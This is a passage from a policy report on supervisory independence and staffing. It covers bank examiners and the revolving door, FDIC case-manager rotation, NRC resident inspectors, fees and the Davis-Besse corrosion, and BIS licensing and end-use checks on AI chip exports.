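On 26 September 2014, the day Bansal emailed the partner, the non-profit news organisation ProPublica published a very different account of the New York Fed's relations with Goldman. According to *Fed Tapes*, an archived ProPublica page, Carmen Segarra was a resident examiner at the bank from November 2011 to May 2012 and secretly recorded 46 hours of audio.

Segarra was assigned to examine how Goldman handled conflicts of interest. At the time, shareholders suing over the energy company Kinder Morgan's takeover of El Paso were accusing Goldman of having a conflict. According to *Judge Abrams Dismisses Whistleblower Suit Against New York Fed*, the law firm Steptoe's summary of her lawsuit, she told her supervisors that Goldman lacked the firm-wide conflicts policy that Federal Reserve guidance called for. She said that they wanted her to change this conclusion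 and dismissed her when she refused. She also complained that examiners discussed their worries about Goldman's deal with the Spanish bank Santander but did not act on them. *How Wall Street defies regulation* (Tully, 2014) quotes her as saying that information was left "floating on air, not acted upon".

The New York Fed disputed this. In a statement printed in ProPublica's *Carmen Segarra's Secret Recordings from Inside New York Fed*, it said it had dismissed her "entirely on performance grounds" and that it "categorically rejects" the allegations about its supervision. It also pointed to several ways staff could take a concern higher. Goldman said it had long had a comprehensive approach to conflicts of interest and that Segarra had unsuccessfully applied for jobs there in 2007, 2008 and 2009. Goldman presumably meant to suggest a grudge, but the applications also show how much a bank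 and its supervisor recruit from the same people.

In *Carmen Segarra v. Federal Reserve Bank of New York et al* (2014), a federal district judge dismissed Segarra's suit, which relied mainly on a law protecting whistleblowers at banking agencies. The appeals court, the Second Circuit (2015), upheld the ruling that she could not use this law against the three individual employees she had sued. In a companion order, *Segarra v. Federal Reserve Bank* (2015), the Second Circuit agreed that she had failed to state a valid claim. When deciding whether to dismiss a suit on that ground, judges ask whether the alleged conduct would break the law if it had happened. The courts therefore never heard evidence on, or decided, whether her supervisors deferred to Goldman.

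Outsiders cannot easily settle the matter. One examiner recorded the 46 hours over seven months, and journalists chose which passages to publish. The New York Fed asked the court to seal parts of her complaint because they contained confidential supervisory information. That request was consistent with the rules Bansal later broke, but those rules also make it hard to check how well a supervisor does its job.

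In response to the publicity, the Federal Reserve Board began a review of whether examiners' views reach senior officials, and Goldman was reportedly changing its conflicts policy to restrict employees' trading in individual shares and bonds, according to ProPublica. But Segarra's complaint was that colleagues avoided confrontation with Goldman. It did not depend on any of them wanting a job there, and rules on later employment would do little about that kind of deference.

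### Leniency or expertise

Economists have two main explanations of why banks hire examiners, and they imply opposite incentives. According to the quid pro quo hypothesis, the job is a delayed reward for leniency, so an examiner overlooks weak controls at a bank she would like to join, and strict examiners get fewer offers. According to the regulatory schooling hypothesis, banks are paying for knowledge of the rules, so the same examiner has a reason to write a long and demanding finding, because the bank will need people who understand it. Schooling could also distort supervision by making it more complicated than necessary, but it would not make it lenient.

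Lucca, Seru and Trebbi (2014), in *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation*, compared these hypotheses using career histories. The main US labour survey yielded only about 15 usable observations of government financial examiners a year, so they collected CVs from a large professional networking site. From these they followed the job moves, between 1988 and 2013, of 34,064 people who had worked at the Federal Reserve, the FDIC, the OCC, the Office of Thrift Supervision or a state banking department.

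More people leave bank supervision for the private sector in booms than in slumps, and slightly more join from the private sector in slumps. In normal years in the 1990s, about 3.5% of the active people in the sample moved from an agency to the private sector, with a peak of 5%. Around recessions before 2007, these departures fell by about 1.35 percentage points, while moves from the private sector to agencies rose by only about 0.15 points. Agencies therefore gained staff in slumps mainly because fewer people left. Hiring became more important after the 2008 crisis, probably because the Dodd-Frank Act had created more work.

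Agencies lose staff just when banks are expanding, which is bad for supervision whatever the motive. The timing also suggests that ordinary job offers explain much of the movement. Workers moved between the agencies and the private sector less than half as often as comparable workers changed jobs within the private sector, and better-educated workers left sooner.

Stays at the agencies have also become shorter. Of those who started in 1988, 88% stayed at least three years, compared with 64% of those who started in 2008. The real decline may be smaller, because someone who spent 18 months at the FDIC in the late 1980s could easily leave it off a CV posted 25 years later, and the sample would then miss her or overstate her stay. People who joined in 2008 had less reason to omit a recent job. Still, the 24-point gap is large enough that some real decline seems likely, and the FDIC's later trouble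 keeping young examiners is consistent with it.

To compare the two hypotheses, Lucca and colleagues counted severe enforcement actions, such as cease-and-desist orders, by each agency in each state and year. If private-sector jobs are a reward for leniency, fewer people should leave the agencies for them when enforcement is heavy.

| When enforcement is heavy | Quid pro quo | Schooling | Found |
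|---|---|---|---|
| Moves from agencies to the private sector | Fewer | More | More |
| Moves from the private sector to agencies | No clear prediction | More | More, by a larger margin |

The results held in comparisons of states within the same year, which rules out the national economy as the cause. They also fit the earlier comparison of state and federal examiners by Agarwal and colleagues, which found that state examiners who gave harsher ratings moved to the private sector more often. But Lucca, Seru and Trebbi also co-wrote that study, so it is not independent support. Lucca also worked at the New York Fed, one of the agencies critics accused of being captured.

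The researchers call the enforcement test "admittedly naïve". One difficulty is that it measures only totals. Suppose 50 examiners leave an agency for banks in a quiet year and 70 in a strict one. If ten of the 70 had softened a finding for the bank that hired them, the totals would still match the schooling hypothesis.

Enforcement is also heaviest where banks are failing. Agencies hire extra staff there and lose many of them when the work runs out, which could raise movement into and out of the agencies even without schooling. The sample also covers everyone who listed one of these agencies on a CV. About 60% of the profiles came from the Federal Reserve, which also employs economists and payment-system staff, so many of the careers may have had nothing to do with examining banks.

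### Following the firm, and following the decision

Shive and Forster, in *The Revolving Door for Financial Regulators* (2017), studied US financial firms that hired people from their regulators. The firms' risk fell soon after the hires, whether measured from share prices or balance sheets. A firm that hired a former regulator for protection from her old colleagues would probably take more risk, so the result favours the view that firms hire for expertise.

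This design can detect a firm that uses its new recruit as a shield, but not what she did for the firm before she left the agency. Hiring her also may not have caused the fall in risk, because a firm that had already decided to become more cautious might hire a former regulator to help.

The most direct evidence of favouritism comes from outside banking. In *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (2018), Tabakovic and Wollmann found that US patent examiners granted significantly more patents to the firms that later hired them. Much of this leniency extended to other possible employers, and it was strongest in years when the firms were hiring. Later patents also cited these patents less often, a sign of lower quality, which makes it less likely that examiners simply joined firms with better applications.

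Patent records let researchers test whether an examiner treats her future employer differently from other firms. Each examiner handles many applications from many firms, each application ends in a recorded decision, and later citations give a rough measure of whether the decision was right. Bank examiners are harder to study this way because they work in teams, managers review their ratings, and the ratings are confidential.

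The small number of cases is a further obstacle. Suppose examiners downgrade banks in 20% of examinations, but in only 15% of those led by someone who later joins the bank. To have a good chance of detecting that difference, researchers would need about 500 examinations led by future employees, even with an unlimited number of others for comparison. The FDIC loses about 90 risk examiners a year. If a quarter went to the private sector, that would be about 23 people. Even if each had led one examination of the bank they joined, collecting 500 cases would take more than 20 years.

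So we can conclude little about individual examiners from the lack of clear evidence for quid pro quo in banking. The patent study shows that officials with good private job prospects sometimes favour the firms that could employ them. Bank examiners might do this less, since a lenient rating can lead to a bank failure and a public inquiry, whereas hardly anyone investigates a weak patent. The best evidence on banking does count against the stronger claim that the staff of lenient agencies are the ones banks hire.

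### Rotation, and the FDIC's case managers

Cooling-off rules apply only after an examiner leaves. Rotation moves supervisors to a different firm after a fixed time and is meant to prevent attachments from forming while they are still employed. The Federal Reserve and the OCC rotate each large bank's supervisors every five years. The FDIC applies a similar rule to its examiners-in-charge at large banks. At small banks, an examiner-in-charge may not lead more than two examinations in a row, according to American Banker's *FDIC should rotate bank examiners to prevent 'capture'*.

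The FDIC does not rotate the case managers of its large banks. Case managers are a bank's main contact, review its examination reports and develop programmes to correct its problems. The FDIC says its rotation policy doesn't apply to them, because one of the policy's criteria is a presence at the bank, which case managers don't always have.

In 2024 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, objected that case managers do much of the work the policy is meant to cover. GAO interviewed examiners of four banks. Examiners of two said managers had changed or deleted findings without consulting them, and one examiner-in-charge found out only when he saw the final report as it went to the bank. Examiners of two banks also reported biased behaviour by case managers, including informal meetings with the bank that may have been inappropriate.

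These accounts come from a few people, and examiners whose managers cut their findings are not neutral witnesses. The interference did not always favour the bank. One team said managers had added a violation to a report without supporting evidence. Still, Segarra described a similar problem, in which the people closest to the bank reached a conclusion and someone above them decided what to do with it.

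When GAO wrote to the FDIC's chairman on 8 June 2026, the FDIC had yet to carry out three priority recommendations, including rotation of case managers (*Priority Open Recommendations*, 2026). It had acted on a related recommendation by requiring managers of large-bank supervision to consult the examination team before making substantive changes to findings. That is probably the more useful of the two changes, because examiners can object before the bank sees the report, however long the case manager has known its executives.

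The agency also loses knowledge when it rotates staff. If a new case manager needs a year to understand a complex bank, then with a five-year limit, about a fifth of large banks have one who is still learning at any time. Senior posts at large banks are hard to fill, as the FDIC found at Signature Bank, and shorter assignments would mean filling them more often.

### What tighter rules cost in recruits

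Some critics want longer cooling-off periods or industry-wide bans. In *Worker Flows in Banking Regulation* (2015), a post on the New York Fed's research blog, Liberty Street Economics, Lucca, Seru and Trebbi warned that restricting moves to banks without changing other incentives could make it harder for agencies to attract and keep talented people. They had not measured this effect, but it follows from their finding that educated staff already leave early, if the prospect of a bank job is part of what draws them to an agency.

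The cost of a ban on joining the industry depends on how many employers it covers. Suppose a senior examiner earns $200,000 and could earn $260,000 at a bank. Present law bars her for one year from joining the bank whose examinations she led, but she can take a similar job at another, so she loses little. A three-year ban on working for any bank would cost her $180,000 and let her knowledge go out of date. If a quarter of recruits expected to make such a move, the average expected loss would be $45,000 each, three-quarters of the most that the FDIC offers towards a trainee's student loans. The effect on applications would be smaller than that figure suggests, because recruits would give less weight to a loss that might be ten years away. People already move between AI companies and the bodies that evaluate them, but AI has only a handful of large firms, so even a ban on joining one would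 rule out much of the job market.

An agency could instead pay lead examiners during a longer cooling-off period. If six of 100 lead examiners left each year, each on a salary of $200,000, paying them all for a year would cost $1.2 million, or about 0.1% of the OCC's annual spending. This would remove most of the financial objection to a ban covering every bank an examiner has recently worked on, including work for the bank through an adviser such as Goldman. Such a ban would have kept Bansal off Bank A's merger, but it would not have stopped Gross, who still worked at the New York Fed, from emailing a friend.

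## US nuclear inspectors, stationed at the plants and paid for by fees

Rotation matters most where an examiner spends years at one firm, as US nuclear inspectors do by design. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses and inspects commercial reactors, stations its own staff at every operating nuclear plant. The plant's owner pays for these resident inspectors' time. They also need to understand valves, pumps and reactor physics, which bank examiners don't study to earn their commissions.

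### Why inspectors moved to the plants

Inspectors originally travelled to the plants from regional offices. A trial of resident inspectors began in 1974, with two inspectors placed to cover four reactor sites between them, according to the NRC's *Resident Inspector Program*. After a study in 1977, the NRC's commissioners approved the idea and started with 20 sites, according to *Is It Working*, an early GAO report. The full programme began in 1978, a year before the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania.

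Stationing inspectors at the plants was meant to improve inspections. A visiting inspector mostly reads the owner's records of work already done, but a resident can watch operators test a pump and enter the control room at any hour.

Congress worried that a single resident inspector might not know enough about every part of a plant, and that daily contact with its staff might make him less objective. The NRC answered the first concern by saying that residents were generalists and that specialist inspectors would cover the subjects beyond them. That works only if the resident recognises when he needs a specialist, which would also be true of resident staff at accelerator clusters.

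From 1988 the NRC assigned each site one more resident inspector than it had reactors, so a site with two reactors had three. It exempted some plants with a long record of good performance, and its staff later proposed reconsidering the policy to make better use of inspectors (NRC, 1999). The minimum is now two residents at each plant. When the commissioners approved wider changes to reactor oversight in 2026, they assumed these two would stay, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis (*Continuing its reform push, NRC approves significant revisions to reactor oversight process*, 2026).

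### What a resident may see, and for how long

On an ordinary day, a resident inspector visits the control room, reads the operators' logbook and watches them run the plant, according to the NRC. Residents move around without an escort and fetch documents themselves. NRC rules require the plant's owner to give them the same immediate access as a regular employee, once they have shown identification and met the security and radiation requirements. Plant staff may not warn one another that an inspector has arrived. Resident examiners at banks have to ask for much of what they read, so nuclear inspectors are considerably freer to find things that nobody offered to show them.

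To qualify, inspectors take classroom courses and train on control-room simulators. A board then questions them on how they would handle situations likely to arise at a plant. Qualified inspectors take a refresher course every three years on the type of reactor at their site, according to an older NRC backgrounder.

Inspectors' training has not always matched their postings. The two main types of US reactor are boiling water reactors, which make steam in the reactor vessel, and pressurised water reactors, which keep the water liquid and use it to heat a second circuit. *NRC's First-line Nuclear Defenders*, a blog post from the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group that often criticises the agency, describes a new graduate who did well in the course on boiling water reactors. According to the post, the NRC promptly sent the graduate to a pressurised water reactor, although it was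 running a course on that type at the same time.

Resident inspectors may stay at one site for up to seven years, two years longer than the limit for supervisors of a large US bank. The longer limit is easier to defend at a nuclear plant because inspectors need time to learn a site's equipment and repair history. It also gives them more time to form the attachments that worried Congress.

### Fees that follow the budget

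Licensees pay for most of the NRC's work. Unlike the OCC, the NRC gets its budget from Congress each year and then sets fees to recover it. A 2019 law, the Nuclear Energy Innovation and Modernization Act, requires it to recover about 100% of that budget, apart from activities that Congress has excluded, such as preparing rules for advanced reactors. According to the NRC's *Fee Schedules; Fee Recovery for Fiscal Year 2026* (2026), the budget is $971.5 million and the exclusions come to $152.6 million. Licensees and applicants therefore cover about 84% of the budget, and taxpayers cover the rest.

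The NRC charges by the hour for work that benefits one identifiable firm, such as an inspection or a licence review. It expects to collect $188.2 million from these charges in 2026, or 23% of its fees. It expects the other $630.6 million to come from annual fees, which pay for shared work such as research and rule-writing.

To set the hourly rate, the NRC divides the cost of its programmes and overheads by the hours that its direct staff will spend on them:

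$788.9 million ÷ (1,582.1 FTE × 1,481 hours) = $337

About $154 of the $337 hourly rate for 2026 pays for the person doing the work. Another $49 covers indirect programme support, and about $133 covers central costs such as computing and the Inspector General. A year earlier the rate was $318. The costs behind the rate then fell by 3.3%, but the hours they are spread over fell by 8.7%, mainly because the agency had 121 fewer full-time-equivalent direct staff. At the previous year's hours, the 2026 rate would have been $307. Licensees therefore pay more per hour when the agency loses staff, unless it cuts its overheads just as quickly.

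The NRC has no financial reason to prolong an inspection or cut it short, because annual fees make up whatever the hourly charges do not bring in. If inspectors spend 100 extra hours at one plant, its owner pays $33,700 more, and the total that all reactors must pay in annual fees falls by about the same amount once the NRC recalculates them. The owner still has a reason to complain about a long inspection.

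The 2026 rule weakens this arrangement for licensing. To carry out a presidential order, it caps the fees for reviews that end in a final safety evaluation. If a review runs past the cap, the applicant stops paying, and the NRC has to get the rest of the money elsewhere, probably from other licensees. The order links the caps to deadlines, so reviewers who want more time will have to justify work that nobody is paying for directly. The cap does not apply to residents' inspections.

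### One reactor's bill

The bill below is for a single-reactor plant over a full year at the new rates. It assumes that each of the two resident inspectors works the standard 1,481 hours and that other NRC staff spend 1,500 hours on inspections and licence changes.

| Charge | Calculation | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Annual fee for an operating reactor | Flat | $5,554,000 |
| Annual fee for spent fuel and decommissioning | Flat | $325,000 |
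| Two resident inspectors | 2 × 1,481 × $337 | $998,194 |
| Visiting inspectors and reviewers | 1,500 × $337 | $505,500 |
| Total | | $7,382,694 |

The 1,500 hours are a guess, but the hourly charges of about $1.5 million are close to the average. The NRC expects to collect $158.6 million for hourly work on power reactors, or $1.67 million for each of the 95 in operation, though some of that comes from applicants for new designs. The flat fees make up 80% of this bill and are the same for small reactors as for large ones.

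A company that owned 20 reactors would pay about $118 million a year in annual fees, 14% of everything the NRC collects. A $3 trillion bank pays a similar share of the OCC's assessments, but it can leave the OCC by changing its charter. No other agency licenses commercial power reactors, so the company would have to close its reactors to leave the NRC.

When a reactor closes, the remaining reactors cover its share of the NRC's annual fees. The NRC divides the $527.6 million that operating reactors owe equally among them, so with 94 reactors instead of 95, each would pay $5.61 million, about $59,000 more. The closed reactor would still pay the $325,000 fee for spent fuel. If ten closed and the NRC cut no costs, the fee for each remaining reactor would rise to $6.21 million. The law caps the annual fee at its 2015 level adjusted for inflation, now $6.537 million, and 15 closures would push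 the fee past that limit.

The number of plants paying fees recently rose by one, when Palisades in Michigan returned to operating status. But because owners split the NRC's costs, they share an interest in a smaller agency, especially when plants are closing and fewer are left to pay. They can't withhold their fees, so they have to argue for a smaller budget before Congress, which sets it.

### New hiring powers and a smaller staff

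The ADVANCE Act of July 2024 was meant to prepare the NRC for a wave of applications to build new kinds of reactor. It lets the chairman appoint exceptionally well-qualified people directly to hard-to-fill posts, either permanently or for up to four years. The chairman can offer them higher pay, signing bonuses and performance bonuses, within limits set by the act.

The NRC hired slowly even though it was outside the ordinary civil service hiring system. An Inspector General audit found that its hiring process had eight steps and took 148 days on average, according to FedWeek. The agency risked losing applicants to other employers while they waited. A third of its staff were already eligible to retire, twice the federal average.

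The power to hire quickly helps little during a hiring freeze, however. In 2025 only the commissioners or the NRC's top manager could approve exceptions to the freeze, and only for jobs they judged critical, according to a transcript of an NRC meeting. The presidential order that led to the fee caps, signed on 23 May 2025, also required the agency to reduce its workforce, although it allowed growth in areas such as licensing new reactors (Government Executive, 2025).

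The NRC's workforce fell 16%, from 2,957 employees in July 2024 to 2,477 in June 2026. Attrition rose from 7.6% in fiscal 2024 to 12.4% in 2025. Nine in ten of those who left retired or resigned, and the agency dismissed only four people. These figures are from GAO's September 2026 report on the NRC's workforce planning, *Nuclear Power*, as cited in *The NRC Lost A Sixth Of Its Staff* (2026), a Freedom Bunker opinion piece that defends the changes.

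The order was only one cause of these departures, because some people had already left through the deferred resignation scheme that also shrank the FDIC. In May 2026 Commissioner Bradley Crowell told senators that the NRC had lost 510 people in 16 months and hired 59, according to FedScoop's *NRC efficiency plan to reuse DOE, DOD data met with skepticism* (2026). GAO counted about 270 hires over the longer period. If the two counts are comparable, hiring fell from about 25 people a month to fewer than four.

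The President's budget for fiscal 2027 would pay for 2,606 full-time equivalent staff at the NRC, according to the American Nuclear Society's *NRC commissioners talk attrition, recruitment, retention at Senate hearing* (2026). That is 196 fewer than in 2026 but about 130 more than the number of people the agency had in June, so the NRC could still need to recruit after the cut.

There are signs that the NRC can do its licensing work with fewer people. It recently approved construction of the first BWRX-300, a small modular reactor, four months ahead of schedule. According to EIN Presswire's *Chairman Capito Asks NRC Commissioners About ADVANCE Act Implementation and Increased Efficiency*, Crowell worries that reviewers, who now handle roughly one application at a time, will soon face several at once for different technologies. He also told the senators that interns and fellows would replace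 the senior staff who had left.

Inspection may be more exposed to cuts than licensing. *Trump has undermined the agency* (Nilsen, 2026) reports an internal proposal to cut the NRC's annual inspection hours by 40%. Officials told Nilsen that resident inspectors would not be affected, so the cuts would fall on visiting specialists. The resident programme has also lost staff. An NRC list of staff on deferred resignation leave in 2025 included six senior resident inspectors, apparently all in one region.

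### Davis-Besse, where two inspectors were on site

Davis-Besse, a nuclear plant in northern Ohio, has a pressurised water reactor, whose cooling water contains boric acid to help control the nuclear reaction. Tubes pass through the vessel head, a six-inch-thick steel cap that closes the top of the reactor. In March 2002, while the reactor was shut down, the plant's owner, FirstEnergy, found that some of these tubes had cracked and leaked, and that boric acid had eaten a cavity the size of a pineapple through the steel.

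Only a stainless steel lining less than a third of an inch thick still held back the water there, and it had begun to bulge and crack. If it had burst and the backup systems had failed, the core would probably have melted. According to GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), the NRC estimated that the head could have lasted another 2 to 13 months.

The corrosion had gone undetected for at least four years, although two resident inspectors worked at the plant and some of the signs were in plain view. In 1998 the rate of unexplained leakage from the cooling system rose from 0.06 gallons a minute or less to as much as 0.8. FirstEnergy repaired a faulty valve in 1999, but the rate settled at two and a half to four times its old level. NRC staff didn't pursue the matter because the leakage was below the agency's limit of one gallon a minute.

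Workers had to clean boric acid off the building's air coolers 28 times between late 1998 and May 2001, something they had seldom needed to do before. The filters on the radiation monitors clogged hundreds of times. In 1999, NRC inspectors noted the clogging and the rust on the filters and called them a "distraction to plant personnel".

A FirstEnergy official said that during a refuelling shutdown in 2000 he had shown one of the resident inspectors photographs of rust-coloured deposits on the vessel head. The inspector didn't remember the photographs but told GAO he would not have thought them significant. The other resident inspector said he would have assumed FirstEnergy would clean the head before restarting. The company recorded that it had done so, but it had left some of the deposits in place.

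Unescorted access did not help because the resident inspectors didn't know what the signs of corrosion meant. The NRC had warned about boric acid corrosion in bulletins and letters, but even the regional inspector who oversaw the work on the vessel head in 2000 was unaware of these warnings. The resident inspectors therefore had no reason to call a specialist, and no specialist knew enough about the plant to contact them. Congress had raised the problem of inspectors' technical breadth when the programme began, and the NRC's solution failed in this case.

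Inspector posts were also vacant. The regional office had no senior project engineer for Davis-Besse for most of the year from June 1997, and again from September 1999 to May 2000, which included the refuelling shutdown. GAO doubted that filling the posts would have been enough, since plant owners write several hundred problem reports a month and inspectors can follow up only a few. The NRC also inspected FirstEnergy less because it rated the company a good performer. The OCC had made a similar mistake when it sent trainees to Washington Federal.

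The resident inspectors' trust in FirstEnergy could have come from working alongside its staff for years, or simply from its good rating. GAO's account of the inspections gives no sign that the inspectors concealed anything or wanted to please the company, but they may have gradually become less sceptical.

### The weight of the owner's costs

The dispute about independence is over a decision that officials above the resident inspectors made a few months before the discovery. In August 2001, after another plant had found cracked tubes, the NRC asked the most vulnerable plants to inspect theirs by 31 December or explain why it was safe to wait. An inspection required a shutdown, and FirstEnergy wanted to wait for its planned refuelling at the end of March 2002. NRC staff drafted an order to shut the plant down, then agreed to let it run until 16 February.

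In December 2002 the NRC's Inspector General concluded that the delay was due "in large part" to a desire to reduce the cost to FirstEnergy. He linked this desire to one of the NRC's official goals, reducing unnecessary burdens on licensees. He also found that the agency seemed to require absolute proof of danger before closing a plant, when the proper test was reasonable assurance of safety.

The NRC's chairman, Meserve (2003), replied for all the commissioners that four of the five findings were "unjustified, unfair, and misleading". He argued that the staff had unanimously agreed that the cracks would pose no significant safety concern before February, and that the cracks turned out to be about as severe as the staff had predicted. He added that the NRC's request had always allowed an owner to justify a later date, and that nobody at the agency had known about the corrosion. Meserve accepted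 only part of the fifth finding, that the staff should have recorded its reasons sooner and confirmed that it understood the precautions FirstEnergy had promised.

He was right that the Inspector General could not fairly judge the decision by a hole that no one at the NRC knew about. But a correct forecast about the tubes does little to justify how the staff reached its decision. GAO later found that they had used guidance written for a different purpose and had underestimated the risk, and that even their estimate was above the level the agency normally accepted. The NRC (2004) objected that a draft of GAO's report was unbalanced. Its staff had conceded more about the inspections. In reply to a second Inspector General report, on the 2000 refuelling, Collins (2004) agreed in *Response to Office of Inspector General (OIG) Event Inquiry Case No. 03-02S* that the NRC needed to get better at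 spotting such problems.

The fees explain little of the decision to wait. Licensees paid for nearly all of the NRC's budget in 2001, but Davis-Besse owed its annual fee whether or not it ran that winter, and the agency would have collected the same total even if the plant had closed for good. FirstEnergy had much more at stake. GAO's figures for a normal refuelling imply that replacement electricity cost about $550,000 a day, so shutting down for three more weeks would have cost the company more than $11 million in electricity alone.

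An agency funded entirely by taxpayers could have given that cost the same weight, since the goal of reducing burdens on licensees did not depend on who paid the NRC. Fees may have mattered indirectly, because owners who pay for the whole system have an ongoing reason to tell Congress that it is too large or too strict, and Congress sets the NRC's budget and can press it to adopt goals like this one. The record on Davis-Besse doesn't show whether that happened.

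The fees also do not explain why no specialist looked at the Davis-Besse vessel head in 2000, because the owner would have paid for the visit. At the 2026 rate, a plant would pay $67,400 for 200 hours of a corrosion expert's time, while the two-year shutdown and repairs at Davis-Besse cost FirstEnergy about $640 million.

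## The US export control bureau, which polices AI chips on an annual budget

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Department of Commerce, comes closer than any other US agency to supervising AI computing. It decides which foreign buyers may have the most advanced AI chips, and its officers visit some of those buyers to check where the chips went. Unlike bank and nuclear supervisors, it can't bill the firms it oversees. The law forbids it to charge for handling a licence application, so it depends on an annual appropriation from Congress.

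### How BIS reviews a licence

AI chips are a small part of the bureau's work. BIS controls exports of dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses, and of some firearms. An exporter applies online, and a licensing officer screens the parties to the sale against internal watch lists. The Departments of Defense, Energy and State can then each recommend approving the application, denying it or returning it without action. If they disagree, an interdepartmental committee tries to settle the dispute. BIS records the decision and may attach conditions to the licence. The bureau has 90 days to resolve an application or refer it to the president.

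The reviewers don't always see the same evidence. According to GAO's *Export Controls* (2025), BIS keeps its reports on the reliability of foreign buyers on a classified website that few people in the other departments can open, and Energy officials don't always know that a report exists. Some reviewers said they had recommended denial just to start the dispute process, because that gives everyone more information.

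Defense officials also named seven licences from which BIS had removed conditions the departments had already agreed on. BIS said it had done so in five cases. In three of them the conditions repeated promises the exporter had made, and in two they concerned goods or uses that weren't part of the application. BIS may have been right about all five, but the other departments learned of the changes only when they searched old licences for precedents.

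### What an end-use check can establish

An end-use check is a visit to a foreign buyer to confirm that it is genuine and uses the goods as the licence allows. BIS makes some checks before it grants a licence and others after the goods have shipped. For AI chips, an officer might go to a data centre and look for the servers listed on the invoice. The officer has no power to enter a building in another country, so the visit needs the buyer's consent and often its government's.

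Suppose a buyer has 1,000 licensed servers and has secretly resold 50 of them. An officer who picks 20 serial numbers at random from the invoice and asks to see those servers has a little over a one-in-three chance of finding them all in place. With 60 serial numbers, the chance falls to about 4%. If the buyer chooses which servers to show, the officer can see as many as 950 and find nothing wrong.

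Even a good sample is valid only for the day of the visit. If the buyer resells the servers a month later, the bureau's records still show a clean check. Counting machines also can't reveal whether the buyer is renting them over the internet to a customer who could not have bought them. An examiner would compare several months of scheduler logs with the operator's customer records and electricity use, ask managers about the gaps, and return the next year.

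BIS made 1,509 end-use checks on goods of all kinds in 2023, about one for every 25 licence applications it processed. It now has 25 enforcement officials stationed abroad and has asked for 65. If 25 officials made all 1,509 checks, each would make about 60 a year, more than one a week. At that pace, 65 officials could make about 3,900 checks a year, or they could make the same 1,509 and spend about two weeks on each, which would be much closer to an examination. Because BIS has to defend its budget every year, it has a reason to choose more checks over longer ones.

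BIS also has special agents who investigate smuggling. Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs BIS, told a House committee in *FY27 BIS Budget* (2026) that in the past year they had helped indict three people over a multi-billion-dollar scheme to divert servers with advanced chips through Southeast Asia.

### Where the new posts went

The bureau's appropriation roughly doubled between fiscal 2013 and 2024, a rise of 52% after inflation. The table shows how BIS used the money, and its post counts include vacancies.

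| Funded posts | 2013 | 2024 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licensing and export rules | 217 | 218 | +1 |
| Enforcement | 171 | 247 | +76 |
| Supply-chain security office | 0 | 104 | +104 |
| Management and other | 15 | 16 | +1 |
| Total | 403 | 585 | +182 |

More than half of the new posts went to an office that BIS set up to keep foreign adversaries out of US communications technology, a task separate from export control. At the end of fiscal 2024, 52 of the 585 posts were vacant.

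Between 2013 and 2023, staffing at BIS kept pace with the workload in enforcement but not in licensing. End-use checks rose by 46% and enforcement posts by 44%. Licence applications processed rose by 53%, from about 114 to about 174 per post. Other licensing work shrank, including requests to classify goods, which fell by a third. If every application, classification and similar request counts as one item, total licensing work rose by 34%.

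A licence for a shipment of AI chips probably takes much longer to review than one for rifle scopes, so these counts are a poor guide to how many people BIS needs. GAO made the same criticism of the bureau's own workload figures, which leave out the time and staff each task requires. BIS last made a long-term workforce plan in 2016, to guide its budgets from 2018 to 2022. It stopped mentioning the plan in its budget requests after 2017, and the employees who had worked on it had left by the time GAO asked about it.

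BIS told GAO that "volatility in the fiscal environment" discouraged it from forecasting beyond the next budget request. That is a fair complaint, since long-term plans are of limited use to an agency that doesn't know its budget for next month. But the bureau couldn't justify its annual requests either. It said it had used a staffing model in a 2024 assessment but didn't include the model in the material it gave GAO. Commerce accepted GAO's recommendation to produce a long-term plan.

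### Fewer licences, and slower ones

Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, told Kessler and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick in a letter of 29 July 2026 that BIS had processed 30,500 licences in 2025, 20% below its average for 2019 to 2023 (Senate Banking Committee, 2026). The average processing time was 62 days, up from 38 in 2023.

A fall in applications could explain why BIS completed fewer, but not why each took longer on average. The average number of open applications equals the number completed each day multiplied by the average time each takes. That gives about 3,950 in 2023 and 5,180 in 2025, a rise of almost a third. The true increase may be larger, because an application that BIS holds indefinitely doesn't count toward the average time until BIS decides it.

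Warren partly blamed staff losses, writing that the Commerce Department had lost roughly 20% of its employees. That figure covers the whole department, including the census and the weather service. She had no figure for BIS, and her first question was how many people had left it since January 2025.

Other explanations concern the bureau's leaders. Warren cited reports that Kessler was holding up applications to review large numbers of documents himself. Mondaq's *More Guards, No Guides*, a law firm's reading of the bureau's budget, mentions reported licence holds in 2025 and instructions to licensing staff not to discuss cases informally with applicants. Such a rule protects officials from lobbying but also stops exporters from clearing up simple misunderstandings by phone.

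Two weeks before the letter, Kessler testified that licences had been "rubber-stamped" under the previous administration, even for sensitive technologies, so he would presumably regard some of the delay as an improvement. He also said penalties had risen from $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025. But he agreed that BIS was short of people, at least in enforcement, where he described officials as "overburdened" with more cases and leads than they could handle.

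### What BIS asked for

For fiscal 2027, which began on 1 October 2026, BIS requested $450 million, compared with $235 million the year before. The White House proposed cutting the Commerce Department as a whole by 12.2% in the same budget.

BIS requested $450 million and a total of 1,077 positions for FY 2027. Mondaq's *BIS seeks significant funding increase for FY 2027* wrongly describes this as "the addition of 1,077 full-time employee positions", while Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS looks to significantly expand enforcement in FY 2027* correctly reports that BIS sought 1,077 positions. Kessler said the enforcement unit would grow from 299 posts to 669, an increase of 370. The request also adds 38 engineers and 40 tariff analysts, for 448 new posts in all. BIS would therefore start from about 629 posts, a plausible rise from 585 in 2024.

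In its *BIS FY2026 Congressional Budget Submission* (2025), the Bureau of Industry and Security requested "$303 million and 830 positions", including 226 for enforcement and 19 for engineers. The remaining 585 positions match GAO's total for 2024.

The table breaks down the 448 new posts. The count of support staff comes from Roll Call's *Lutnick urges boost for trade enforcement at BIS* (2026).

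| New posts | Number | Cost | Cost per post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enforcement agents, with 23 support staff | 313 | $151.9 million | $485,000 |
| Staff to develop leads and help prosecute cases | 57 | Up to $27 million | Up to $475,000 |
| Specialised engineers | 38 | $11.7 million | $308,000 |
| Analysts for tariff investigations | 40 | $19.8 million | $495,000 |

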